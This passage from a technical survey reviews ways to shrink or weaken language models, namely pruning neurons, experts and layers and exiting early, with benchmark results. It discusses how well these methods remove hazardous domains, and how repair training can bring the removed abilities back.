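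The averages also don't show how uneven the losses were. In the summed version with half its neurons, Qwen3 kept 61% of its performance overall but almost completely lost the ability to write programs. It solved 0.6% of the problems in HumanEval and 4% of those in MBPP, two standard sets of Python exercises. Zhou and colleagues then repeated the pruning with calibration text from only the five domains, out of eleven, in which the model writes out its answers. They removed the same number of neurons by the same rule, but the model now solved 63% of HumanEval and 67% of MBPP, and its overall retention rose to 70%.

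### Whole experts

Most of the weights in a mixture-of-experts model are in the experts, which all have to be in memory because the router might pick any of them. Deleting an expert means deleting its matrices and its entry in the router, which then picks from the remaining experts.

A popular score for ranking experts is REAP, which Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, introduced. It measures how much an expert adds to the layer's output when the router uses it. With $p_j(x)$ for the router's weight on expert $E_j$ and $\mathcal{X}_j$ for the set of calibration tokens that the router sends to it, the score is

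$$S_j = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}_j|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}_j} p_j(x)\, \lVert E_j(x) \rVert_2.$$

REAP averages an expert's contributions over only the tokens it receives, which protects rarely used specialists. Suppose one expert handles 1,000 calibration tokens and adds a vector of weighted length 1 each time, while another handles 10 tokens and adds one of weighted length 5. Summing the contributions would give the first expert a score of 1,000 and the second a score of 50. REAP gives them 1 and 5, so the specialist ranks higher.

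The procedure is "one-shot" because the developer scores and deletes experts once, with no training afterwards. The developer runs the calibration text through the full model, records each expert's router weights and output norms, computes the averages, and then deletes the lowest-scoring quarter or half of the experts in every layer. Where the router would have picked a deleted expert, it picks the next-highest-ranked remaining expert instead. For models of up to about 110 billion weights, Lasby and colleagues used 1,024 calibration samples of 2,048 tokens each.

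They tested this on models of up to a trillion weights. The table shows how removing half the experts affected the two largest models. The calibration data included programming and tool use.

| Test | Qwen3-Coder-480B, full | Half the experts | Kimi-K2, full | Half the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 63.6% | 61.9% | 63.1% | 62.4% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench) | 54.0% | 52.2% | 55.4% | 57.6% |
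| Using tools, overall | 69.0% | 67.4% | 66.6% | 56.4% |
| Using tools over several turns | 38.0% | 37.1% | 35.5% | 16.4% |
| Multiple choice | 75.0% | 69.2% | 78.0% | 64.3% |

Coding tests showed no loss in the smaller Kimi-K2, but its score for using tools over several turns fell by more than half. Ranking experts badly does much more damage. When Lasby and colleagues ranked experts only by how often the router picked them, Qwen3-Coder with half its experts removed wrote correct code 1% of the time.

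Instead of deleting experts, one can merge several into one by averaging their weights. Lasby and colleagues argue that this does lasting damage, because the router can no longer vary the mixture of the merged experts from token to token. On most of their models, halving the number of experts by merging cut coding accuracy by over 20%, compared with about 7% for REAP, but merging did nearly as well as REAP on multiple choice. *DPMA* (Irureta, Imaz and colleagues, 2026) uses an optimizer to choose how many experts each layer keeps and whether to delete each expert, merge it or pass its tokens to another. With three quarters of the experts removed, this method beat the best competitor by up to 6.7 points. However, all eight tests were multiple choice, the format on which merging had done nearly as well as REAP despite its larger losses on coding.

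No score for ranking experts seems to be best for every model. In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) removed half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B using the same calibration text. REAP gave the best results on Qwen. On Gemma, it lowered the score on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, by 16.5 points, while ranking experts by the total weight that the router gave them lowered it by 3.7 points, which was within the margin of error. When Jha kept only a quarter of the experts, REAP ruined Gemma and ranking by total router weight ruined Qwen. So a developer has to try several scores on each new model and test the resulting variants on real tasks. Perplexity can't replace these tests, because deleting half of Qwen's experts at random improved its perplexity on code from 5.38 to 4.82 but lowered its HumanEval+ score from 89% to 31%.

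Removing experts always saves memory but doesn't always save time, since each token still passes through the same number of experts. Jha found that it didn't speed up text generation. In *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Janati, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) removed half the experts from the older Mixtral-8×7B and measured 49% less memory use and 37% less time per token. They attribute the speedup to reduced memory traffic and warn that its size depends on the implementation.

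### How calibration data decides what survives

All of the scores above rank experts by what they do on the calibration text, so an expert that matters only for chemistry scores low if the text contains no chemistry. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on general web text instead of programming examples, coding accuracy collapsed, and some of the pruned models produced nothing coherent and scored 0%. Hu and colleagues explain that general text favours experts that contribute moderately to everything. Specialists barely respond to such text, so the method discards them.

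Pruning can leave a model's performance in one domain almost unchanged if the calibration text comes from that domain. Jha used a mix of 70% programming and 30% general text on Qwen3.6 and removed 128 of the 256 experts in each layer. The HumanEval+ score went from 89.0% to 89.6%, which is no real change. The score on MBPP+, a larger set of Python problems, fell from 77.2% to 72.8%. That drop was statistically significant, so "all the code" in the paper's title is a slight overstatement. Perplexity rose by 2% on programming text and 131% on general chat, so nearly all of the damage was outside coding, as Jha intended.

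Pruning has worked less well when it tries to preserve all of a model's abilities. Jha cites work by He and colleagues in which pruning experts caused performance on writing code to collapse, and attributes this to pruning a general model and testing it across all domains. Janati and colleagues used general instructions to choose which experts to remove from Mixtral. Removing half of them lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, from 44.8% to 28.8% at best. When they chose experts at random or by the size of their weights, the score fell to about 16%, not far above guessing.

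However, this failure can sometimes be avoided. Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, calibrated Qwen3.6 on biomedical text alone and then on a mix of biomedical and general text. With half the experts removed, the mix gave a general score of 0.92, compared with 0.69 for biomedical text alone, and lowered the medical score only from 0.838 to 0.833. With three quarters removed, the mix raised the general score from 0.39 to 0.60 but lowered the medical score from 0.67 to 0.56, so a developer would have to choose which ability to favor.

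The number of experts probably explains much of the difference. Qwen3.6 has 256 experts in each layer and Mixtral has 8, so each Mixtral expert holds a much larger share of the model's abilities. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer, was also fragile. Removing an eighth of its experts after calibration on biomedical text reduced its general ability by 32%.

The aim also affects which score to use. In *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) express most of the common scores with one formula that combines how often the router picks an expert, how much weight it gives the expert, and how large the expert's output is. They calibrated on web text, code and mathematics in turn and compared which experts scored lowest. The first two quantities changed a lot with the text, while the average output size changed much less.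 They therefore recommend using only the average output size to keep a model balanced across domains, and adding the router measures to preserve performance in one domain.

### Errors that the usual scores miss

A pruned model can keep its test scores and still become less truthful. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested for this on biomedical text by removing up to 87.5% of the experts from four models. They had three other language models judge whether the pruned models' summaries contained claims that the source didn't support.

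In most cases, removing up to half the experts did not clearly reduce accuracy within biomedicine. GPT-OSS was an exception. With half its experts removed, it kept 96.9% of its overall score on biomedical writing tasks, but 17.3% of its summaries of related research contained unsupported claims, up from 10.5% with three eighths removed. Standard measures of how closely a summary's wording matches a reference did not reflect the increase. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, the share of these summaries with unsupported claims rose from 20.1% in the full model to 44.7% with half the experts removed, and the same measures again hardly changed on that task. Its overall score did fall by 7.9%, which would have given a developer some warning.

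The decline started earlier outside the calibration domain. Removing three eighths of GPT-OSS's experts raised the rate of unsupported claims in its news summaries from 1.3% to 11.1%.

Some of these errors are hard to notice. With only a quarter of its experts removed, Qwen3 changed a concentration from nanograms to milligrams per millilitre, an error of a factor of a million, and two of the three judges missed it. In a small comparison with human reviewers, the judges agreed well with people on heavily pruned models but no better than chance on lightly pruned ones, though this rests on just eight samples. This suggests that the judges may be least reliable on variants that still look fine, which is where a developer most needs them.

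Comparing summaries side by side can also mislead. The share of Qwen3.6's summaries with an unsupported claim rose from 11.9% with half its experts removed to 17.9% with three quarters removed. But when judges compared the summaries from the three-quarters version with the full model's, it seemed to make fewer unsupported claims than before. Its summaries had shrunk from 205 words to 97, so they contained fewer claims of any kind.

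This matters for the fallbacks described earlier. A hospital that switches to a weaker model in an emergency can plan for reduced abilities, but a model that gets units wrong while writing as fluently as before is more dangerous than one that fails obviously.

### Keeping one domain and removing another

Most of this work aims to keep a domain. The developer supplies text from that domain, and the method protects the weights, neurons or experts that the text uses and can remove the others. The safety uses in the previous section mostly require removing one hazardous domain and keeping the rest. A model that has kept its coding ability may still have knowledge of virology. Jha's coding variant was much worse at predicting general chat, but that result doesn't show how much virology knowledge remained.

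Dangerous capabilities may also fall within the domain the developer wants to keep. A variant pruned for coding, for example, would probably keep much of the full model's skill at finding security holes. A variant pruned for biomedicine could keep the knowledge that a biosecurity team most wants removed.

A developer could reverse the method by scoring the parts on hazardous text and deleting those that score highest. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that this would partly work. They took the top 6.25% of neurons for each of several kinds of text. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Domains therefore have some neurons of their own. But the overlap between domains is two to four times what chance would give, so deleting one domain's top neurons would also delete some of another's. Samples from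 the same domain also differ somewhat in their top neurons, so which neurons are deleted would depend on the sample the developer used.

Deleting whole experts is a blunter tool for this purpose. When Zhou and colleagues widened the selection to the top 12.5% of neurons, the tenth of experts richest in a domain's neurons held between 36% and 62% of them. The rest were spread over experts that mainly serve other subjects. (A later section covers methods that aim at a single capability, and another covers models trained so that a domain is easier to take out.)

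An experiment by Jha shows how much different domains depend on the same experts. He ranked experts by the ratio of their contribution on coding to their contribution on general text, and kept the top half. Although these experts were the most specialized in coding, the resulting model scored 20% on HumanEval+ and often repeated itself in loops. The discarded experts included many that contributed heavily to every kind of text, and Jha thinks they handled basics such as syntax and formatting. A developer who removes a hazardous domain has to keep such experts, even if they also contribute to that domain.

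After a deep cut, the list of deleted experts is little help in working out which abilities have gone. Jha checked this on the Qwen variant that kept only a quarter of its experts. If it failed a problem because it had lost particular experts, the full model should have relied on those experts more for that problem than for others. It barely did, with a difference of 1 percentage point that could have been chance. Jha concludes that the damage is a diffuse loss of capacity. The only way to find out what a cut removed is to test for it, including in domains that nobody meant to touch. Refusing harmful requests is one of the behaviours to test, because programming examples contain few such requests and so do little to protect it. (A later section examines this.)

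Such tests also have to account for the model recovering lost abilities. When Jha showed the models a failed test case and let them try again, this same variant gained 3.9 points more from the second attempt than the full model did. He then trained the variant on about 1,900 of the full model's answers, keeping the remaining experts frozen. This took under three hours on one desktop machine. The variant's HumanEval+ score rose from 78.7% to 84.1%, closing about half the gap to the full model. Its perplexity on general chat, which pruning had raised from 5.2 to 30.9, fell to 9.4, although three quarters of the experts were still missing. Jha's results also show that perplexity is an unreliable measure of ability, and he didn't train on hazardous material. Still, a developer who plans to publish a pruned model shouldn't assume that removing the experts that supported an ability removes it permanently.

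## Removing whole layers

The cuts described so far thin out a model's layers, but a developer can also delete entire layers. This is easy to do because the software stores them as a list. The result is an ordinary model with fewer steps, so it runs faster on any hardware. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, by Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, reports that removing a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers made it 1.3 times as fast and cut its memory use from 15.0 to 11.7 GB.

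### Why a model survives losing a layer

Each layer adds its output to the running vector, so the vector that leaves the last layer is the embedding plus the sum of all the additions:

$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} f\big(x^{(\ell)}, \theta^{(\ell)}\big).$$

Here $x^{(\ell)}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$, $\theta^{(\ell)}$ is the layer's weights, and $f$ includes both its attention and its feed-forward part. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) points out that each layer uses the sum so far to compute the term it adds. Deleting a layer therefore removes its term and also changes the input to every later layer, so it can do more damage than removing one of many independent terms would. The damage should be small if the layer barely changed the vector, and early layers should usually be worse to lose than late ones,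 because more layers depend on them.

Late layers tend to change the vector very little, partly because each layer in most current models rescales its input to a standard size before using it. The additions therefore stay about the same length while the running vector keeps growing. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, calculate that in an untrained model the vector's length grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers. If every addition had length 1 and were perpendicular to the vector so far, the vector would have length 2 after four layers, and the fifth layer would turn it by 27 degrees. After 30 layers it would have length 5.5, and the next layer would turn it by only 10 degrees.

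Trained models show a similar pattern. *FoldGPT* (2024) found that the cosine similarity between input and output (the cosine of the angle between them) was above 0.9 in most middle layers. *Void in Language Models* (2025) summarizes an explanation in which the same growth may also stop deep layers from learning much.

### Choosing which layers to remove

Men and colleagues turned this similarity into a score called Block Influence, which is one minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output:

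$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{x_t^{(\ell)} \cdot x_t^{(\ell+1)}}{\lVert x_t^{(\ell)} \rVert\, \lVert x_t^{(\ell+1)} \rVert}\right],$$

where the average runs over the tokens $t$ of the calibration text. In the example above, the fifth layer would score 0.11 and the 31st would score 0.02. The developer runs the text through the model once, ranks the layers and deletes those with the lowest scores. Gromov and colleagues use a close relative of this method. They look for a block of consecutive layers whose input and output point in nearly the same direction, and delete the whole block.

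Removing layers from the end is even simpler and needs no data, but the final layer usually has to stay. When Men and colleagues removed the last layer of Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 7.6 to 13.4. Removing only that layer's attention part raised it to 7.65, so nearly all the damage came from losing the feed-forward part, which they think helps the output matrix turn the vector into token scores. Gromov and colleagues therefore started at the second-to-last layer and worked backwards. Without repair training, accuracy soon fell almost to the level of guessing. With a little repair training, this method nearly matched their similarity method on question answering. They conclude that the repair fixes the mismatch at the cut rather than teaching the model anything new.

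The two rules can still produce very different variants. Shrestha and colleagues used each rule to remove a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, then repaired both variants the same way. Each kept about 90% of the full model's performance on multiple-choice tests. On XSum, where the model summarizes news articles, the Block Influence variant kept 75% and the one cut from the end kept 3%. Llama kept only 4% of its XSum performance after losing just two layers from the end, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93% after the same cut.

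Both rules also ignore how layers depend on each other. In an example from *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026), layers 27 and 10 are the two least harmful to remove individually, but removing both gives a perplexity of 15.45, while removing layers 10 and 11 gives a slightly better 15.43. To account for this, Ding, Tong and colleagues measure how much the model's performance $u$ changes when layer $i$ is added to a set $S$ of remaining layers, $u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)$, and average this over many sets. A 32-layer model has over four billion possible sets, so they test a sample and train a small network to predict the rest.

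The two methods give nearly the same results when two layers are removed, but very different results when many more are. With nine layers removed and no repair, Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 2,550 on Wikipedia text under Block Influence and 45 under Ding and colleagues' method. The older Llama-2-7B also has 32 layers, but removing nine by Block Influence raised its perplexity to only 82. Gromov and colleagues suggest that models trained on more data for their size may have fewer redundant weights, which might explain why Llama-3-8B got so much worse than Llama-2-7B.

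### The claim that deep layers are dispensable

Researchers have been removing layers from transformers since at least 2019. That year, *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* prepared a model for layer removal by randomly skipping layers during training, and found that removing the first or last half was especially harmful. In March 2024, Men and colleagues and Gromov and colleagues separately reported that a surprising number of layers could be removed from models trained without this preparation.

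Men and colleagues removed nine of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers without repair training, and its MMLU score fell from 45.4% to 44.0%. Gromov and colleagues used up to 328 million tokens of repair training on one graphics card, and could remove close to half the layers of Llama-2-70B before its MMLU score collapsed. In every model they tried, the score stayed almost flat up to a threshold, then dropped abruptly to the level of random guessing. The threshold was 45% to 55% of layers for the Llama-2 models, 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models of the time. A developer who judged the variants by MMLU alone would therefore see almost no weakening until the score collapsed.

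These claims rested mainly on tests in which the model picks an answer. Gromov and colleagues used MMLU and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Men and colleagues reported that Llama-2-7B retained an average of 86% of its performance over 13 tests, but the full model was already at chance on two of them, so removing layers could not have lowered those scores much. On XSum, a summarization test, Llama-2-7B's score fell from 19.4 to 0.7, while Llama-2-13B's fell from 23.5 to 17.6. Men and colleagues acknowledged that removing layers did more harm on tasks that require writing, and suspected that small errors build up as the text gets longer.

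Both papers also reported damage that didn't show up in MMLU scores. When Men and colleagues removed nine layers from a 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose from 8 to 41 while MMLU stayed at 43%. Gromov and colleagues found that pruning Llama-2-70B by any amount lowered its scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. They proposed that shallow layers are important for storing knowledge, while deep layers are used for more complicated tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

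They also tested whether pruned models simply fail whenever they have to write many tokens. When Llama-2-70B wrote out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, its score still stayed flat over a wide range of cuts. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the full model scored about 43% in this format, compared with 69% when it answered directly, so its score had much less room to fall.

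### What repair training recovers

Shrestha and colleagues studied how much of the lost ability pruned models can recover with modest resources. They removed a quarter of the layers from each of four models, then trained each pruned model on the full model's answers to a large set of prompts. This worked much better than training on the answers that came with the prompts. The table gives retention after Block Influence pruning and repair on about 90,000 answers. The repair used a single 80 GB graphics card.

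| Model | Multiple choice (7 tests) | Written answers (4 tests) | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3% | 63.4% | 75.8% | 63.4% | 39.0% | 75.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 85.9% | 45.5% | 25.9% | 38.9% | 29.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80.5% | 46.8% | 32.9% | 28.3% | 39.8% | 86.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1% | 42.1% | 39.5% | 50.9% | 71.5% | 6.6% |

The gap between choosing an answer and writing one is smaller than it looks. Correcting each multiple-choice score for guessing lowers Llama's average from 90% to about 76%. Much of that drop comes from OpenBookQA, a science test on which the full model scored only 9 points above guessing. Without that test, the corrected average is 86%. Llama still clearly kept more of its knowledge than of its coding ability, retaining 97% of its above-chance score on MMLU.

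Knowledge doesn't always survive layer removal. After the Block Influence cut, Qwen kept only 31% of its above-chance score on MMLU, about the same as on GSM8K. When Shrestha and colleagues removed layers from the end instead, it kept 59% on MMLU and 15% on GSM8K. How much knowledge a model loses relative to reasoning therefore depends on the model and on which layers are removed.

Shrestha and colleagues then tried a repair designed to favour GSM8K. The full model wrote eight solutions to each training problem, and the pruned model trained on about 54,000 of them with all its weights adjustable. For Qwen, they also used GSM8K problems to choose which layers to remove. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%, and Mistral's reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

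Other training methods recovered more accuracy than these figures show. In the first experiment, training on general prompts used less compute and brought Llama to 60.1% on GSM8K and Mistral to 18.2%, both higher than with training on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems with checkable answers, brought a Mistral variant with seven layers removed to 28.5%, but further training then made it worse.

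The largest repair effort Shrestha and colleagues examined was Nvidia's, for the depth-pruned version of Minitron. Nvidia removed half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, then trained the pruned model on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original, a combination of pruning and distillation covered in a later section. After Shrestha and colleagues added their own repair training, the model scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+, or 49% and 34% of the original's performance.

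Shrestha and colleagues treat this as only suggestive evidence, because Minitron differs from their own variants in its training data, the number of layers removed and how Nvidia chose them. Nvidia also reported better results after later training on mathematics, code and instructions, which the published version had not undergone. Shrestha and colleagues found that full recovery didn't happen with the methods and resources they tried, but they don't claim it is impossible.

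These experiments also indicate how much of the lost ability an outsider could recover from a published variant. The best repair, which used the full model's answers as training data, left Llama with 76% of its original GSM8K score, compared with 47% when the repair used the public answers that came with the same prompts. A developer who keeps the full model private would deny outsiders the better training data, but if the model is available as a paid service, an outsider may be able to collect its answers.

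Layer removal also offers a choice of strengths. The table shows Llama's retention after different Block Influence cuts, each followed by repair.

| Layers removed (of 32) | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.2% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 75.5% | 55.8% | 96.3% |
| 6 | 81.8% | 65.5% | 53.0% | 78.8% |
| 8 | 75.8% | 63.4% | 39.0% | 75.4% |

Scores on written tests decline gradually as layers are removed, unlike the MMLU scores in Gromov and colleagues' experiments, so they are a better guide for a developer who wants a set of fallbacks. But coding scores fell more than grade-school mathematics scores in every variant, and each variant needs its own repair run.

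### Broken arithmetic and runaway answers

Some of the loss is in very basic skills. When asked how many eggs 32 chickens lay at 6 a day, one pruned model set up the problem correctly but calculated 32 times 6 as 364. To test arithmetic without requiring a written solution, Shrestha and colleagues asked 200 questions with one-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", and checked only the model's next token. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama could still cause a large drop in performance.

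After a quarter of the layers were removed, accuracy on these questions averaged 29% across three models, compared with 10% for guessing a digit. Repair training recovered only part of the loss. When Nvidia's method removed half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, its accuracy fell from 58% to 13%, and Minitron's long training did not restore it.

Code showed a similar loss of basic skills. After Shrestha and colleagues removed layer 23 from Qwen, the model made far more bracket errors, such as closing a square bracket with a round one. One such error stops a program from running, even if the model's approach to the problem is right. A summary with a clumsy word is still usable, which helps explain why XSum scores often fall less than code scores.

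Pruned models also tend to repeat themselves, but Shrestha and colleagues found that this doesn't fully explain their falling scores. In Qwen and Llama, removing certain layers ruined their mathematics while the text remained fluent. In Mistral, removing layer 24 made the model ramble after a valid answer but didn't lower its score. Repetition can do more harm when a model reasons at length. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) tested whether pruned models still benefit from extra reasoning before they answer. Removing even a few layers could destroy this benefit while knowledge scores stayed stable. The models got stuck in loops and checked their own work less, and a small amount of fine-tuning helped little.

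A model that never stops generating text may still have found the answer. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) studied reasoning models with individual weights removed and describes cases in which the model reaches the correct answer but doesn't commit to it. Its scoring rule counts these responses as wrong. If the same thing happens after layer removal, a low score could overstate how much reasoning ability the model has lost, because a user could read the answer in the unfinished text.

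### Whether abilities sit at particular depths

If knowledge sat in some layers and reasoning in others, a developer could choose which to weaken by choosing which layers to remove. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing one layer at a time. On a retrieval task, where the model must find the value paired with a given key, removing one of the first few layers of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while removing any later layer made almost no difference. On GSM8K, a math benchmark, the paper reports that accuracy depends strongly on middle and deep layers.

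This division has exceptions. In Qwen3-8B, the layers that mattered most for GSM8K included layer 6, near the start, as well as layers 23 and 35. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote out its reasoning, its shallow and middle layers mattered most, and removing the most important of them lowered its score by 60 points or more. The older LLaMA-1 7B also lost retrieval accuracy when certain middle layers were removed.

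The scoring method also affects which layers seem important. Song and colleagues scored the same models on MMLU in two ways. When they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the listed options, only the earliest layers seemed important. When the model had to generate its answer, removing middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially. The second result conflicts with Gromov and colleagues' finding that Llama-2-70B could lose many layers and still answer MMLU questions by generating text, though that model was much larger and had repair training.

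Results on HellaSwag also appear to conflict. Gromov and colleagues class it as a reasoning test and found that removing blocks of mostly deep layers lowered scores. Song and colleagues class it as a test of common sense and found that it relied on early layers, while removing single later layers had little effect. Both results may be right, since a model could still work well without any one deep layer but not without several. But they are poor evidence that each ability depends on layers at its own depth.

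Individual deeper layers may not correspond to particular skills. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured how skipping layers changed the computation in later ones. Nearly all layers mattered for predicting the next token, but those in the second half depended very little on each other's results. Deeper models seemed to spread the same kinds of computation over more layers rather than add new kinds at the end. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found similar under-use of depth in Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, though its measures are somewhat unstable. If deep layers mostly share the same work, removing some of them will weaken that work in general rather than remove one chosen skill.

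### Hazardous knowledge after a depth cut

In most of these experiments, removing layers harmed multi-step reasoning and code well before it harmed the recognition of facts. Layer removal is therefore a blunt way to weaken a model and may leave hazardous knowledge in place, though none of these studies tested whether it does. WMDP is a multiple-choice test, the format that layer removal tends to harm least. A variant like the repaired Llama, which kept nearly all of its MMLU score, would probably keep most of its WMDP score too.

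A model with layers removed might still be less dangerous. Breaking into a computer system can take working code and a long series of dependent steps, so removing layers would probably reduce hacking skill more than knowledge of biological viruses. It would also weaken ordinary programming skill, which many customers want most. Someone seeking facts could get them from the weakened model and do the reasoning alone or with another model.

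A variant that scores no better than guessing on WMDP might still contain the knowledge. Shrestha and colleagues report that a Llama variant cut by Block Influence scored 24.2% on MMLU after training on a public set of instructions with their original answers. When the full model supplied the answers instead, the score was 65.7%, close to the full model's own 67.9%. The lower figure comes from an earlier study by Lu and colleagues, so the two runs may differ in other ways. But about 50,000 answers to general instructions are unlikely to have taught the model that much of MMLU's content, which suggests that most of the knowledge was still in the remaining layers.

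## Stopping the computation early

With early exit, a developer keeps all of a model's layers but takes its output before the last one. The weights don't change, so the developer can undo this at any time. Most researchers use early exit to save time, and let the number of layers vary from token to token. A developer who wants a weaker model needs every token to stop at the same layer, which is much harder to do well without extra training.

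### Reading an answer from a middle layer

*LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava et al., 2024) applied the output matrix after every layer of Llama-1-7B, not just the last, to see how the model's answers formed as it completed a Python function. The top-scoring tokens from early layers were irrelevant, and the final answer usually appeared a few layers before the end. For one token, though, "range" ranked first as early as layer 7, lost first place between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it. Tokens needed 23.45 of the 32 layers on average, so even a perfect rule for when to stop would have saved only about a quarter of the computation.

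The output matrix often can't turn a middle layer's vector into a plausible token. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) tested this halfway through the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B. An early token counted as acceptable if it was among the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the full model's probability. Applying the output matrix directly gave an acceptable token at most 1.4% of the time. First multiplying the vector by an extra trained matrix, called a readout, raised the rate to between 61% and 78%, depending on the kind of text.

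Training a readout takes little compute. The developer runs at least sixty typical prompts through the model and trains the extra matrix to reproduce the full model's token choices, without changing the model's own weights. A more elaborate readout with three times as many weights raised the acceptance rate only from 63.8% to 64.5%. Kaplan concludes that the acceptance rate is limited by the information available at that depth.

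### The confidence rule

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, known as CALM, developed the standard way of deciding when to stop. They built on work on translation models that Elbayad and colleagues published in 2020. For each new token, the procedure is:

1. Run the next layer and compute a confidence score $c_i$ between 0 and 1.
2. Compare the score with a threshold $\lambda$.
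3. If $c_i \ge \lambda$, output the most probable token at this layer and stop. Otherwise, go back to the first step.

A token that never reaches the threshold goes through every layer.

One possible score is the gap between the two highest token probabilities. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and these probabilities are 0.70 and 0.10 after layer 4. The gap is 0.60, so the model runs layer 5. If the probabilities are then 0.92 and 0.03, the gap is 0.89 and the model stops. In Schuster and colleagues' tests on summarization, translation and question answering, this score let an 8-layer model skip more than half of its layers with only a minor loss in quality. They also tried stopping when a layer barely changed the running vector, but that often worked less well than using the same number of layers for every token.

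They chose the threshold using sample prompts and a statistical test. The test guarantees, with 95% probability, that the average difference from the full model stays within a tolerance the developer sets. The guarantee assumes that later prompts resemble the samples. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) points out that the experiments mostly used small models.

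The saving is easy to calculate. If 60% of tokens leave a 32-layer model at layer 16 and the rest run to the end, the average is

$$0.6 \times 16 + 0.4 \times 32 = 22.4 \text{ layers},$$

or 70% of the computation. If layers were the only cost, the model would run 1.43 times as fast. Kaplan timed a 28-layer model on a laptop with 60% of tokens leaving at half depth, and it ran 1.35 times as fast. Most of the shortfall comes from the confidence check, which involves multiplying by the output matrix. For this 7-billion-weight model, a check costs as much as 2.4 layers. For the 0.5-billion-weight model, it costs as much as 9.2 of the 24 layers, so checking after every layer would defeat the purpose. *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore checks only once every few layers.

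### The gap that a skipped layer leaves

Early exit causes a problem for later tokens, because attention in every layer uses information from earlier tokens. To avoid recomputing this information, the model stores two vectors per token in each layer: a key, used to score the token's relevance, and a value, which holds the information that attention retrieves. In a 32-layer model, a token that stopped at layer 16 has no keys or values in layers 17 to 32, so if the next token runs all 32 layers, it can't retrieve information from the stopped token in those layers.

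CALM fills the gap by copying the exiting token's running vector to every skipped layer and computing a key and a value from it there. This takes much less computation than running the layer. To measure how much the copying hurts quality, Schuster and colleagues let each token stop at the first layer whose most likely token matched the full model's, so that only the copying could cause errors. The model used an average of 1.53 of its 8 layers, and its summaries scored 38.24, compared with 38.32 for the full model. Copying the exit layer's finished keys and values instead lowered the score to 23.02.

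LayerSkip avoids the gap by running every layer in the end. The early layers draft several tokens, and the remaining layers then check the whole draft at once, which is faster than producing the tokens one by one. The model keeps the draft up to the first token that differs from the full model's, and uses the full model's token there. Elhoushi and colleagues report speedups of 1.34 to 2.16 times. Because the full model checks every token, this method doesn't weaken the model.

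Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, compared four existing remedies on Llama-3.2-1B and found that each lost speed or accuracy. Their own method makes 4-bit copies of the layers and sends tokens that exit early through the copies of the remaining layers, which fill in the keys and values. It needs no training and ran 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast as the full model. But every token still passes through some version of every layer, so this method is also of little use for making a model weaker.

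Early stopping is harder when a service processes many requests in one batch, because some tokens are ready to stop before others. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (2025) tested rules that make the whole batch stop or continue together. Stopping when any token or most tokens were ready lost most of the accuracy, while waiting for all of them meant the batch almost never stopped early.

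### Saving work or capping ability

A confidence threshold saves computation on easy tokens but leaves the full model available for hard ones, so it doesn't cap what the model can do. If someone asks for help with a difficult attack on a computer system, the model should still run the later layers for the tokens that need them.

The confidence score can be badly wrong. Kaplan gave sixty arithmetic problems to three models, each of which solved all sixty when run in full. When the models could exit at half depth with a confidence threshold of 0.7, they solved 10, 12 and 28. Asked for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons, one model introduced a figure of 1,000 miles. The usual measure of quality, the share of early-exit tokens that are acceptable, did not reveal this failure. For the model that solved 12 problems, the share was 87%, the highest for any of the seven kinds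 of text he tested. An answer was about 200 tokens long, and perhaps five of those tokens contained the result.

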